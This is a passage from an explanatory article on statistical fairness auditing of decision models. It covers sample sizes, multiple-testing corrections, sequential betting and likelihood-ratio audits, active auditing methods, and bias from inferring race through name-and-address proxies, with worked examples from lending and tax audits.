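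The bootstrap produces an interval for almost any measure. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the observed one, with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor repeats this a few thousand times, recalculates the measure each time, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When cases are not independent, the auditor can resample whole clusters, such as job postings with all their applicants. But the bootstrap can't supply information that the sample lacks. If the model selected none of the 10 women in a sample, their selection rate is zero in every resample too.

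### What a distribution-free guarantee costs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any approximation. The simplest way to know a gap to within 5 points with 95% confidence is to know each group's rate to within 2.5 points, and to allow each estimate half of the 5% error probability. Each group then needs

n = ln(2/0.025) / (2 × 0.025²) = 4.382/0.00125 ≈ 3,506 people.

This requires more samples than necessary, because it allows for both estimates being off by the full 2.5 points in opposite directions. Applying the inequality directly to the difference gives an error probability of at most 2 exp(−nε²), so n = ln(2/0.05)/0.05² ≈ 1,476 per group is enough.

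The normal approximation needs fewer still. Its required sample size per group is n = 1.96² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/0.05², which is largest, at 769, when both rates are 50%. If both rates are 5%, it falls to 146, while Hoeffding's figure stays at 1,476 because the inequality does not depend on the rates. Hoeffding's inequality requires more cases, but its guarantee holds at every sample size and every true rate. At a rate of 5%, a group of 146 would contain only about seven selected people, too few to trust the approximation.

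Measuring equal opportunity requires more applicants than measuring the gap in selection rates, because only qualified applicants count. Suppose 25% of applicants in each group are qualified, and the model selects about 30% of all applicants and 80% of the qualified ones. By the normal approximation, measuring the gap in selection rates to within 5 points requires 646 applicants per group. Measuring the gap among the qualified to the same precision requires 492 qualified people per group, or about 1,970 applicants. Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,476 applicants per group for the gap in selection rates and exactly four times as many, 5,904, for the gap among the qualified.

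### Many subgroups and false alarms

Comparing two large groups can hide disparities within them. Suppose a model selects 60% of Black women and 60% of White men, but 20% of Black men and 20% of White women, and the four groups are the same size. The selection rate is then 40% for women, for men, for Black applicants and for White applicants. Pooling across jobs can similarly hide disparities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines the recommendations of pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screen applicants for many employers. Across all positions combined, every racial group's ratio was above 0.8. The paper argues for analysing each position separately, since a vendor's overall figure can mask disparities at particular employers.

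Five yes-or-no attributes produce 2⁵ = 32 full combinations, or 242 subgroups when we include those that leave some attributes unspecified, such as "women over 40". A sample of 2,000 people has about 62 per full combination on average, but the rare combinations contain almost no one. If each attribute applies to 20% of people independently of the others, the sample contains on average fewer than one person with all five.

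Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor runs 32 independent tests at the 5% level on a perfectly fair model, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of the 32 subgroups at 5%/32 = 0.16%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% because of the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several events happening is no more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. The z-value must then exceed 3.16 instead of 1.96, and a confidence interval of the same width needs about 2.6 times as many people.

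The sample required from each subgroup grows slowly with the number of subgroups, because that number enters Hoeffding's formula through a logarithm. At 95% confidence, estimating one rate to within 5 percentage points takes 738 people. Estimating 32 rates that precisely, with 95% confidence in all of them at once, takes 1,431 people in each subgroup, and a million rates would take 3,501 in each. Auditors still lack enough people in the small subgroups, since 32 subgroups of 1,431 already add up to about 46,000 people.

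The same care is needed when taking several measures of one group. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) warns that separate intervals for true and false positive rates don't by themselves give a joint guarantee. For two 95% intervals, the union bound guarantees only that both will contain the true rates at least 90% of the time.

### Why the largest gap looks too large

Auditors often summarise disparities across many groups by the largest gap between any two of them. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) defines a multi-group violation this way. The largest gap measured in a sample tends to be too high because sampling error helps determine which groups have the highest and lowest observed rates. Suppose 32 subgroups have 50 people each and the true selection rate is 40% in all of them. The standard error of each observed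 rate is 6.9 points, and the largest observed gap will average about 29 points even though every true gap is zero.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found an upward bias in all six summary measures they examined, including the largest difference and the variance across groups. For the variance they give the bias exactly:

expected variance of observed rates = variance of true rates + average squared standard error.

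In the example, the variance of the true rates is zero and the average squared standard error is 0.4 × 0.6/50 = 0.0048, so on average the whole observed variance is noise. Subtracting an estimate of that noise removes the bias.

Bootstrapping reintroduces bias because each resample adds a second round of sampling noise to the first, so Lum and colleagues subtract both. In their simulations of 100 groups with different true performance, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance in only 10% to 15% of runs without correction, 60% to 68% with one correction, and 93% to 95% with both.

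They also examined a model trained on the Adult dataset, which contains income records from the 1994 US census. The uncorrected intervals for the variance in true positive rates across races and age groups excluded zero, while the doubly corrected ones included it. The uncorrected result is weak evidence, because the variance of unequal observed rates is always positive and an uncorrected interval will exclude zero on almost any data. The corrected result is informative, but it shows only that the data are consistent with equal rates.

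The largest gap measured between groups tends to overstate the true largest gap, so a small value is reassuring to an auditor. A large value may be entirely noise when there are many small groups.

### Searching a rich class of subgroups

An auditor can check all 32 combinations. But 30 yes-or-no attributes define more than 200 trillion subgroups, counting those that leave some attributes unspecified, so the auditor needs a faster way to find the worst one. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns et al., 2017) proved that finding the worst subgroup is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a known problem in machine learning. The problem is to find a rule that predicts a label somewhat better than chance whenever a given class of rules contains one, without assuming that any rule in the class is accurate.

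A short calculation shows the connection. Let D = 1 if the model selects a person, let p be the overall selection rate, and let g = 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else. Kearns and co-authors weight each subgroup's disparity by its share of the population:

Pr(g = 1) × |Pr(D = 1 | g = 1) − p| = |average of g × (D − p)|.

The subgroup g can also be used to predict D, by predicting "selected" for members and "rejected" for everyone else. If p is 50% and the subgroup's selection rate is above average, this prediction is correct with probability ½ + 2 × (weighted disparity). For example, a subgroup that makes up 10% of people and has a selection rate of 90% has a weighted disparity of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so it predicts the model's decisions with 58% accuracy. Finding a subgroup with a large disparity therefore amounts to finding a rule that predicts decisions from protected attributes,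 and any fast method for one problem would also solve the other.

Agnostic learning is computationally hard in the worst case for almost every interesting class of rules, so auditing is too. Kearns and co-authors add that heuristics often solve such learning problems in practice, and that auditors can use the same heuristics. An auditor can confirm a disparity found this way on fresh data, but a disadvantaged subgroup may still exist if the search finds nothing. Weighting by subgroup size can also hide large disparities in small subgroups, since a 40-point gap in a subgroup with 1% of the population scores only 0.4 points.

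Even when the computation is feasible, the sample may not support claims about so many subgroups at once. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) addresses this problem with the bootstrap. In each resample of the data, the method computes the difference between every subgroup's disparity and its disparity in the original data, scales these differences by subgroup size, and records the largest. The 95th percentile of these maxima, scaled back for each subgroup, gives bounds that hold for all subgroups simultaneously with about 95% probability. Without the scaling, the noisy estimates for tiny subgroups would make every bound too wide to be useful.

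Overlapping subgroups share people, so their errors tend to be correlated. The bootstrap accounts for this correlation and gives tighter bounds than the Bonferroni correction. It also works for infinite collections of subgroups, provided they are simple enough, such as all ranges of age and income. Finding the largest error in each resample can still require checking every subgroup, so the computational problem remains. The guarantee is also only approximate in small samples. In one simulation, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held 84% of the time with 100 cases and about 90% with 1,600.

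Cherian and Candès use a stricter standard for certifying subgroups as fair than for flagging them as possibly unfair, because they regard a false certificate as the worse mistake. They limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, but for flags they limit only the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With m subgroups and a limit of 10%, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 10%/m, and flags that subgroup and all those before it. In the COMPAS data on 6,781 defendants, it flagged nearly every subgroup under the age of 25 as having a false positive rate more than 5 points above average, a pattern that the usual comparison by race alone would not have revealed.

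### How often verdicts change

Ferrara and colleagues measured how much the result of a fairness check depends on the data split. They randomly split the COMPAS data into training and test sets 20 times, trained a new model each time, and flagged any subgroup whose selection rate differed from everyone else's by more than 10 percentage points. One small subgroup was flagged in roughly half of the splits. Under their own tests, which account for group size, the result for this subgroup was the same in all 20. On the Adult data, however, the result for one subgroup changed with the split under both methods.

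Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the 20 models. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) separated the two sources by drawing 10,000 samples of 1,000 people, once with retraining and once with a fixed model. The fairness measures varied widely in both cases.

A test can also give consistent results because it is too weak to detect a disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model rejects 90% of people overall, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before their test can detect a disadvantage. For a smaller subgroup, the test will return "no violation" on every split, however the model treats its members.

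An audit's recommendation can be as unstable as its verdict. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) audited census-based prediction tasks, comparing five training methods and recommending one in each audit. Tomar then repeated the audits with a new random seed, which also changed the sampled rows. The recommendation changed in 53.8% of the pairs of runs.

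Sampling intervals help identify which verdicts are fragile, even when the sample stays fixed. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) changed how computers ran the same trained models on the same people, for example by storing numbers with fewer digits to save memory. For one language model with 24 billion parameters, this reduced a gap between the sexes from 5.7 to 4.2 points, which turned a fail into a pass at a 5-point tolerance. Across three smaller models, such changes reversed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose sampling interval contained the pass mark, and none of the other 43.

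## Audits that sample until they can decide

Hoeffding's inequality and ordinary significance tests assume that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. But the right size depends on the gap, which the auditor doesn't know yet. A sample of 50 people per group is usually enough to detect a 30-point gap, so an auditor who paid for 1,450 per group didn't need most of them. The obvious alternative is to test after each batch and stop once the result is clear.

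### Why repeated testing breaks a 5% test

Repeatedly testing a growing sample causes the same problem as testing many subgroups, because each test is another chance of a false alarm and the auditor stops at the first alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives false alarm rates for clinical trials, whose organisers often checked the results every four to six months. When two treatments are equally good, testing at the 5% level finds at least one significant difference 19% of the time with ten equally spaced looks, and 37% of the time with a hundred. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain.

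Pocock's remedy is a stricter significance level at each look, about 1% for ten looks and 1.58% for five. In one lymphoma trial with five looks, the last comparison of two drug combinations had a p-value of about 4%. That would have been significant in a single test, but Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive". The correction works only if the organisers decide beforehand how many times they will look. An auditor who monitors a model in daily use often cannot do this, because the monitoring has no fixed end.

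### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that lets the auditor check the result after every case and stop at any time. If the model is fair, the chance that the test rejects it is at most α, however long the audit lasts. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

The auditor acts as a gambler who doubts that the model is fair, and starts with a wealth of 1. Before seeing each pair of decisions, one for a man and one for a woman, the auditor picks a stake λ between −1 and 1. A positive stake is a bet that the model favours men. With Y = 1 for selection, the wealth then changes as follows:

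new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (Y for the man − Y for the woman)).

If the selection rates are equal, the difference in brackets averages zero, so the multiplier averages 1 and the game is fair. If the rates differ, a well-chosen stake makes the wealth grow exponentially. The auditor declares the model unfair once the wealth reaches 1/α times its starting value, which is 20 times when α = 0.05.

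The limit of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose the auditor audits many fair models and stops betting on each one if wealth reaches 20. No stopping rule turns a fair game into a profitable one, so the average final wealth is at most 1. If wealth reaches 20 in a share q of the audits, those audits contribute at least 20q to that average, so q is at most 1/20.

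Here is a short run with a fixed stake of ½.

| Pair | Man | Woman | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected | Rejected | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Rejected | Rejected | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Selected | Rejected | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | Rejected | Selected | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Selected | Rejected | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 6 | Selected | Selected | 1 | 1.69 |
| 7 | Selected | Rejected | 1.5 | 2.53 |
| 8 | Selected | Rejected | 1.5 | 3.80 |

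Four more pairs in which the model selects only the man would bring the wealth to 19.2, just short of the limit. A fifth would bring it to 28.8, and the auditor would stop and reject. If the budget ran out while the wealth was still 3.80, Chugg and colleagues would let the auditor draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and reject if the wealth is at least 20U, which would happen 19% of the time here. The overall error probability stays at 5%, provided the auditor does this only once and collects no more data afterwards.

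The right stake depends on the gap between the two groups' selection rates. If the model selects 40% of men and 20% of women, a typical audit with a stake of ½ reaches 20 in about 64 pairs. If the rates are 42% and 40%, the same stake loses money in the long run, because wins are only slightly more frequent than losses and each loss outweighs a win. The best fixed stake is then about 0.04, and a typical audit needs about 7,250 pairs, more than a hundred times as many for a gap one-tenth the size.

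The best stake isn't known in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start the stake at zero and adjust it after each pair using the Online Newton Step algorithm. The guarantee still holds because each stake depends only on past results. If the true gap is Δ, the expected number of pairs is at most a constant times (1/Δ²) × log(1/(αΔ²)). No test of this kind can improve much on this bound in the worst case.

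Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with permutation tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Running an uncorrected permutation test after each batch was occasionally faster than betting, but only with a very high rate of false alarms. Halving the significance level at each batch kept false alarms within the permitted rate when the data source stayed the same, but usually made the test slower than betting. In another experiment, an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 steps. Betting detected the change and kept its error guarantee. Even the corrected permutation tests sometimes exceeded their permitted rate of false alarms, because they are valid only if the data come from one unchanging source.

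### Tolerances, certificates and many groups

To allow a tolerance ε, the auditor splits the starting money between two games. In the first, the multiplier is 1 + λ(difference − ε), with λ positive, so the bet makes money on average only if the model favours men by more than ε. The second game is the same with the groups swapped. The auditor rejects if either game multiplies its own starting money by 2/α = 40. The expected number of pairs now grows roughly as 1/(Δ − ε)².

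This test can only reject, so low wealth does not show that the gap is within the tolerance. To certify the model, the auditor has to bet that the gap is within the tolerance, using two games with multipliers of 1 + λ(ε − difference) and 1 + λ(ε + difference), and pass the model only when the wealth in both games reaches 20. This is an anytime-valid version of the equivalence test.

With many groups, the auditor can run one game for each. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways to combine the games. The Bonferroni correction for 32 groups raises the limit from 20 to 640, which roughly doubles the time a game takes to reach it. Averaging the 32 wealths and stopping when the average reaches 20 is never slower, since a single game at 640 is enough to lift the average to 20. Multiplying the wealths, which requires independent data streams,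 can be much faster when many groups show small gaps. If all 32 wealths are 1.1, their product is already 21. But if one is 640 and the other 31 have fallen to 0.8, the product is only 0.6. The paper therefore combines averaging and multiplying in a test that does well whether few or many groups are affected. A rejection shows that at least one group has a gap, but doesn't identify which.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) applies Ville's inequality to complaints. Its test flags groups with unusually many reports of harm and limits the chance of ever flagging a group wrongly to α. Criteria that adjust for a legitimate factor are harder to test. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) notes that no test of whether decisions are independent of group, given other factors, has useful power without further assumptions. The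 difficulty arises when a factor is continuous, such as income, because hardly any two people share the same value. The paper's betting test works well when the auditor knows the distribution of one of the variables given the factors, and is designed to remain useful when the auditor has to estimate that distribution.

### Intervals that hold at every sample size

An auditor who wants an estimate as well as a verdict can use an adaptive concentration inequality, which is a version of Hoeffding's inequality that stays valid when the data determine the sample size. Bastani and colleagues use one in their tool VeriFair. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated rate at the moment of stopping is within

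ε(δ, n) = √((0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) × ln(24/δ)) / n)

of the true rate, whatever rule the auditor used to stop. The first term, which pays for the repeated looks, grows extremely slowly with n.

After 738 cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, while the adaptive inequality gives 9 points. Narrowing the adaptive margin to 5 points takes about 2,430 cases, 3.3 times as many. But with the adaptive inequality, the auditor can stop as soon as the confidence interval lies entirely on one side of the required rate. If the true rate is 30 points from the required rate, a typical audit ends after about 64 cases.

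### Likelihood-ratio audits and what the auditor can see

Pitsiorlas and colleagues use a third approach, which can either pass or fail a model. After each query, they find the two selection rates that make the data most likely, once assuming the gap between the rates is over the tolerance and once assuming it is within it. The test statistic Λ is the natural logarithm of the first likelihood divided by the second. They declare a violation when Λ reaches 2.77, which means the data are about 16 times as likely under the best violating rates as under the best compliant ones. They pass the model when Λ falls to −1.56, which means the data are about 4.75 times as likely under the compliant rates. Otherwise they continue, up to 4,000 queries or the end of the audit pool.

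In large samples with n people per group and rates near 50%, Λ is close to nd² if the observed gap exceeds the tolerance and −nd² if the gap is within the tolerance, where d is the distance between the two. With 200 people per group, a tolerance of 5 points and an observed gap of 2 points, Λ is only about −0.2, so the audit continues.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested neural networks that predict whether a person earns over $50,000, using census data from California and the older Adult dataset. They compared men and women with a tolerance of 5 points. The auditor saw either the decisions, the scores between 0 and 1 behind them, or the logits, the unbounded numbers that the network converts into scores. The table gives the usual verdict and the average number of queries over 20 runs for the larger of the two basic networks.

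| Property and data | Gap in the pool (points) | Decisions | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, California | 9.2 | Violation, 2,349 | Violation, 2,157 | Violation, 708 |
| Demographic parity, Adult | 17.2 | Violation, 191 | Violation, 94 | Violation, 77 |
| Equal opportunity, California | 2.0 | Pass, 2,711 | Pass, 1,060 | Undecided, 3,329 |
| Equal opportunity, Adult | 7.5 | Undecided, 2,751 | Undecided, 2,757 | Undecided, 2,512 |

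More access made the audit faster for demographic parity, but the benefit was inconsistent for equal opportunity. On the Adult data, the equal opportunity audit rarely reached a verdict even with full access to logits.

The faster audits compare the groups' average scores or logits, which can be equal even when the groups' selection rates differ. Suppose a model selects everyone who scores above 0.5. If every man scores 0.55, while half the women score 0.2 and half score 0.9, both groups average 0.55, but the model selects all of the men and only half of the women. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore call these proxy audits. The 5-point tolerance has no exact equivalent on the score or logit scale, so the auditor has to choose a separate tolerance.

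They also warn that the two boundaries carry no exact error guarantee. The formulas behind them come from Abraham Wald's 1945 test for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, but "within the tolerance" and "over the tolerance" each cover many possible pairs of rates. Repeated looks are again a problem, because with unlimited queries a model whose gap exactly equals the tolerance would drift across one boundary or the other by chance, and well over 5% of such audits would end in a declared violation. Wrong verdicts were still rare in the experiments with decisions only, where the only ones were 2 rejections in 20 runs on a compliant model.

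Indecision was far more common. Between 25% and 30% of the demographic parity audits on the California data were undecided, as were 70% to 80% of the equal opportunity audits on the Adult data. A fixed-sample audit of equal opportunity on the Adult data gave the right answer every time, but it queried all 3,362 qualified people in the pool, so it calculated the pool's gap directly. The undecided sequential audits also reached the end of the pool, but they returned no verdict because their likelihoods treat each case as an independent draw from an infinite population. An auditor whose claim concerns only the pool should switch to direct calculation once every case has been queried.

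### Choosing the most informative queries

In all these methods the cases arrive at random. In active auditing, the auditor instead uses the answers so far to choose what to ask next. The chosen cases are no longer representative, so their raw average can be misleading. Chugg and colleagues correct for this by weighting each case by how under-sampled its type is, but the weighting can require more samples. If the auditor samples one type of applicant at a quarter of its natural rate, their bound on the expected number of pairs grows about sixteenfold. Other active methods avoid weights by learning a model of the system's behaviour.

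*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann et al., 2026) estimates the gap in ranking accuracy between groups. For a system that detects hate speech, ranking accuracy is the probability that it scores a random hateful comment above a random harmless one from the same group. The paper's method, BAFA, starts by querying the system on a small sample of comments. It then trains two small language models to reproduce the system's scores on that sample, one with the largest gap compatible with those scores and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two. BAFA next queries the comments on which the two models disagree most, and repeats the process until the range between the two gaps is narrow enough.

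On a pool of about 50,000 comments, with a system that the researchers had deliberately biased, BAFA needed 144 queries to bring its average error below 0.02. Random sampling balanced across groups and labels needed 5,956, about 41 times as many, but the estimate of 5,956 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652. In the second case, GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's occupations from short biographies, and BAFA needed 340 queries while the same baseline needed 1,748. For an error of 0.05, BAFA needed 148 and the baseline 212. That comparison means little, because the true gaps were between 0.02 and 0.045, so an auditor who guessed zero without any queries would also have been within 0.05.

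These savings are based on how many queries it took to get close to the known true gap. A real auditor doesn't know that gap and has to rely on the interval. For the comments, BAFA's interval contained the true gap at least 95% of the time. For the biographies, it did so only 33% to 37% of the time, although it missed by about 0.01 on average. The small models imitated the first system well but GPT-4.1-mini poorly. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the interval as a guarantee when the small models differ this much from the audited system, so BAFA is better suited to finding a good estimate with few queries than to certifying one.

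Ajarra and Basu prove guarantees for active auditing, under stronger assumptions. Their auditor, ALeBi, sends queries that each contain one person from each group, and the provider returns only the differences between the decisions. With two groups, the answer is 1, 0 or −1. ALeBi starts with a class of candidate "bias probes", functions that predict these differences, and Ajarra and Basu assume that one is correct. ALeBi draws combinations of people at random, queries a combination only if the remaining candidates disagree about it, and discards every candidate whose prediction does not match the answer.

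With probability at least 1 − δ, the final probe is wrong on at most a fraction ε of combinations. Each wrong prediction is off by at most 2, so a probe that is wrong on 2.5% of pairs gives the average gap to within 5 points, apart from any error in estimating that average. For suitable classes and small ε, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so halving the tolerance adds a modest number of queries, whereas with random sampling it would quadruple the number needed.

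Ajarra and Basu's lower bound limits how far any active auditor can improve on this. It depends on the "multi-star number", which is the size of the largest set of queries where some baseline probe has, for each query, an alternative probe that differs from it on that query alone. If the baseline is correct, only the matching query can rule out each alternative, so the auditor has to check them one by one. Alternatives that differ only on very rare combinations don't matter at tolerance ε. Every active auditor therefore needs a number of queries roughly proportional to the multi-star number or to 1/(2ε), whichever is smaller. A second term in the bound requires more queries when the class of probes is more complex. The bound applies to learning the whole probe, and estimating the gap alone may take fewer queries, because very different probes can have the same average.

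In experiments on COMPAS and two smaller datasets, ALeBi generally had a much smaller error after 1,000 queries than direct sampling or model reconstruction. Reconstruction sometimes had essentially zero error, in cases where the true model was among its candidates. Ajarra and Basu compare errors at the same number of queries, so their results are not comparable with BAFA's 41-fold reduction in queries. The basic version of each method assumes that the provider answers an auditor as it would anyone else.

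### Why audits stall near the tolerance

A sequential audit takes longer the closer the true gap is to the tolerance. As with a fixed sample, halving the distance between the two quadruples the number of cases needed. The next table applies the approximation Λ ≈ nd² to a 5-point tolerance, assuming selection rates near 50% and an observed gap equal to the true one.

| True gap (points) | Distance from tolerance | People per group | Verdict |
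|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 620 | Pass |
| 3 | 2 | 3,900 | Pass |
| 4 | 1 | 15,600 | Pass |
| 4.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 million | Pass |
| 5.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 million | Violation |
| 6 | 1 | 27,700 | Violation |
| 7 | 2 | 6,900 | Violation |
| 10 | 5 | 1,100 | Violation |
| 15 | 10 | 280 | Violation |

The measured query counts follow the same pattern. For demographic parity, the gap was 12.2 points above the tolerance in the Adult data and 4.2 points above it in the California data. Under the inverse-square relationship, the California audit should take about 8 times as many queries, and it took 12 times as many. The datasets also differ in their selection rates, so the two figures need not match exactly.

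Betting stalls for the same reason, since close to the tolerance the wealth grows at a rate proportional to the square of the distance from it. Bastani and colleagues prove that their procedure stops with probability 1 except in special cases, chiefly when the model is exactly at the tolerance. The interval around the estimate then keeps shrinking but, unless the sample is misleading, never excludes the tolerance. Choosing queries actively can reduce the number needed for a narrow interval, but the auditor still cannot decide while the interval contains the tolerance.

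An auditor who must return "pass" or "fail" by a deadline is close to guessing in these cases. With 2,000 people per group and rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is 1.6 points. If the true gap is 5.1 points and the auditor compares the observed gap with 5, the model passes about 47% of the time. No test can combine a 5% error probability for every possible gap with a fixed budget and a definite answer. Allowing "undecided" as a verdict preserves the error probability and the fixed budget. An "undecided" verdict should not count as a pass, because a provider could then avoid a finding by restricting the number of queries.

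A regulator can reduce the number of undecided cases by declaring in advance a range of gaps for which either verdict is acceptable. Wald's test calls this range, which lies between its two hypotheses, a "zone of indifference". If gaps under 4 points should pass and gaps over 6 should fail, sampling about 13,500 people per group and comparing the observed gap with 5 points is enough to keep both kinds of mistake at or below 5%. Between 4 and 6 points, the verdict may still depend on chance, but either one is acceptable. A purely sequential test can still run for a long time when the true gap lies inside the zone, so an audit needs a maximum sample size as well as a stopping rule. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests these long runs as a possible reason why medical researchers seldom adopted Wald's test.

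## Errors that more data does not remove

Sampling error shrinks as an auditor collects more cases, but some errors do not, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. This happens when the auditor does not know who belongs to which group, when the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters or exists only for people the model selected, or when the population changes after the audit.

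### Guessing group membership from names and addresses

US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but generally doesn't let them ask for it, except on mortgage applications. Auditors of other loans therefore use proxies, usually a person's name and address. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

Pr(race | surname, area) ∝ Pr(race | surname) × Pr(area | race).

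Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.04% of all Black people and 0.01% of everyone else. For a resident with that surname, the probability of being Black is 0.3 × 0.04/(0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 63%. The formula assumes that surname and address are independent within each race, which is false if relatives live near each other.

Errors in these guesses can distort the measured gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods and two groups.

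| Neighbourhood | Group A approved | Group B approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 49 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 73 of 100 |
| Low income | 6 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 27 of 100 |
| Both | 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The true gap is 10 points. An auditor who knows only the last column and each neighbourhood's racial mix might assign every applicant to the majority group in their neighbourhood. The approval rates would appear to be 73% for A and 27% for B, a gap of 46 points. With a million applicants in the same proportions, the auditor would still report 46 points, with a sampling margin of only 0.2 points.

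Chen and colleagues propose a weighted estimator, which counts each person in the high-income neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. It gives approval rates of 59.2% for A and 40.8% for B, a gap of 18.4 points. This estimator is correct if the two groups have the same approval rate within each neighbourhood. Here the lender approves B more often than A in both neighbourhoods, so the estimated gap is too large. If the lender favoured A within neighbourhoods, the estimated gap would be too small.

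Chen and colleagues studied about 17 million mortgage applications, for which lenders record race. They found that assigning each applicant to one race overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each race understated the gaps. Raising the probability threshold for assigning a race from 50% to 90% increased both the overstatement and the share of applicants left out, which rose from 6.5% to 63%.

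Good classification accuracy doesn't prevent these errors. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, applied a version of BISG that also uses first names to 1.85 million North Carolina voters. The method matched voters' reported race in 81% of cases, but it classified 32% of Black voters as White. Local car insurance premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters by reported race, and $3.42 higher by proxy race. Mixing up the groups would by itself have reduced the estimated gap to $1.71. But both the mistakes and the premiums depended on where people lived, which raised the estimate to $3.42.

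### What the data can rule out

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, calculate the range of gaps consistent with the data, which they call the partial identification set. In the high-income neighbourhood, the lender approved 73 people and only 30 residents belong to B, so at least 43 of those approved belong to A. At most 70 do, because A has only 70 residents there. In the low-income neighbourhood, between 0 and 27 of those approved belong to A. Group A's overall approval rate is therefore between 43% and 97%. The lender approved 100 people in total and each group has 100 members, so B's rate is 57% if A's is 43%, and 3% if A's is 97%. The gap, A's rate minus B's, could be anything from −14 to +94 points, and more data in the same proportions would not narrow that range.

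The range narrows when the proxies predict race more accurately. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group and the approval totals stayed the same, the range would be 36 to 56 points. The range also narrows when the proxies predict the decision well. If the lender approved everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other, the gap would be exactly 40 points with the original racial mix.

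When Kallus and colleagues used county and income as proxies for race in mortgage data, the ranges were wide and all included zero. They got clearer results for an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Genetic variants predict both race and the right dose. Using these as proxies, they found that among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to identify those who were Asian.

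Measuring no gap between proxy groups is also weak evidence of fairness. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can be fair to the groups a proxy assigns and unfair to the real ones. Suppose the lender approves 50 members of A in the first neighbourhood, and 30 members of A and 20 of B in the second. Both proxy groups then have an approval rate of 50%, but the true rates are 80% for A and 20% for B.

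*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates similar ranges for counterfactual fairness, which concerns whether a decision would have changed if the person's race had been different. Recording race isn't enough to determine this, because nobody can observe the same person's decision under both races.

### Racial disparities in US tax audits

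Extra assumptions can make the range narrow enough to be useful. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million US tax returns for 2014. The tax authority doesn't record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from name and address. They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways, with the weighted estimator and with the slope of a regression line of audits on that probability.

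The weighted estimate is too low if Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same estimated probability. The slope is too high if taxpayers with a higher estimated probability face more audits than others of the same race. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues found that both conditions held among the roughly 2.5 million taxpayers they could match to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race.

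The audit rate for Black taxpayers was therefore between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher than for other taxpayers, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. The sampling interval for the lower figure ran only from 0.81 to 0.82, so nearly all the uncertainty came from the missing race data. Without the two conditions, the method of Kallus and colleagues could not even establish which group had the higher audit rate.

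Because a condition fails in the lending example, the true gap of 10 points lies outside the range from the weighted estimate (18.4 points) to the slope (46/0.4 = 115 points). In the tax study, the true gap among matched taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners, was also outside the range, but only slightly above the supposed upper limit.

A small sample with known group membership is therefore useful even when too small to measure the gap directly. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) use such a sample to check the two conditions. They also extend the method to other criteria, including equal opportunity. On voter data, their ranges were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods.

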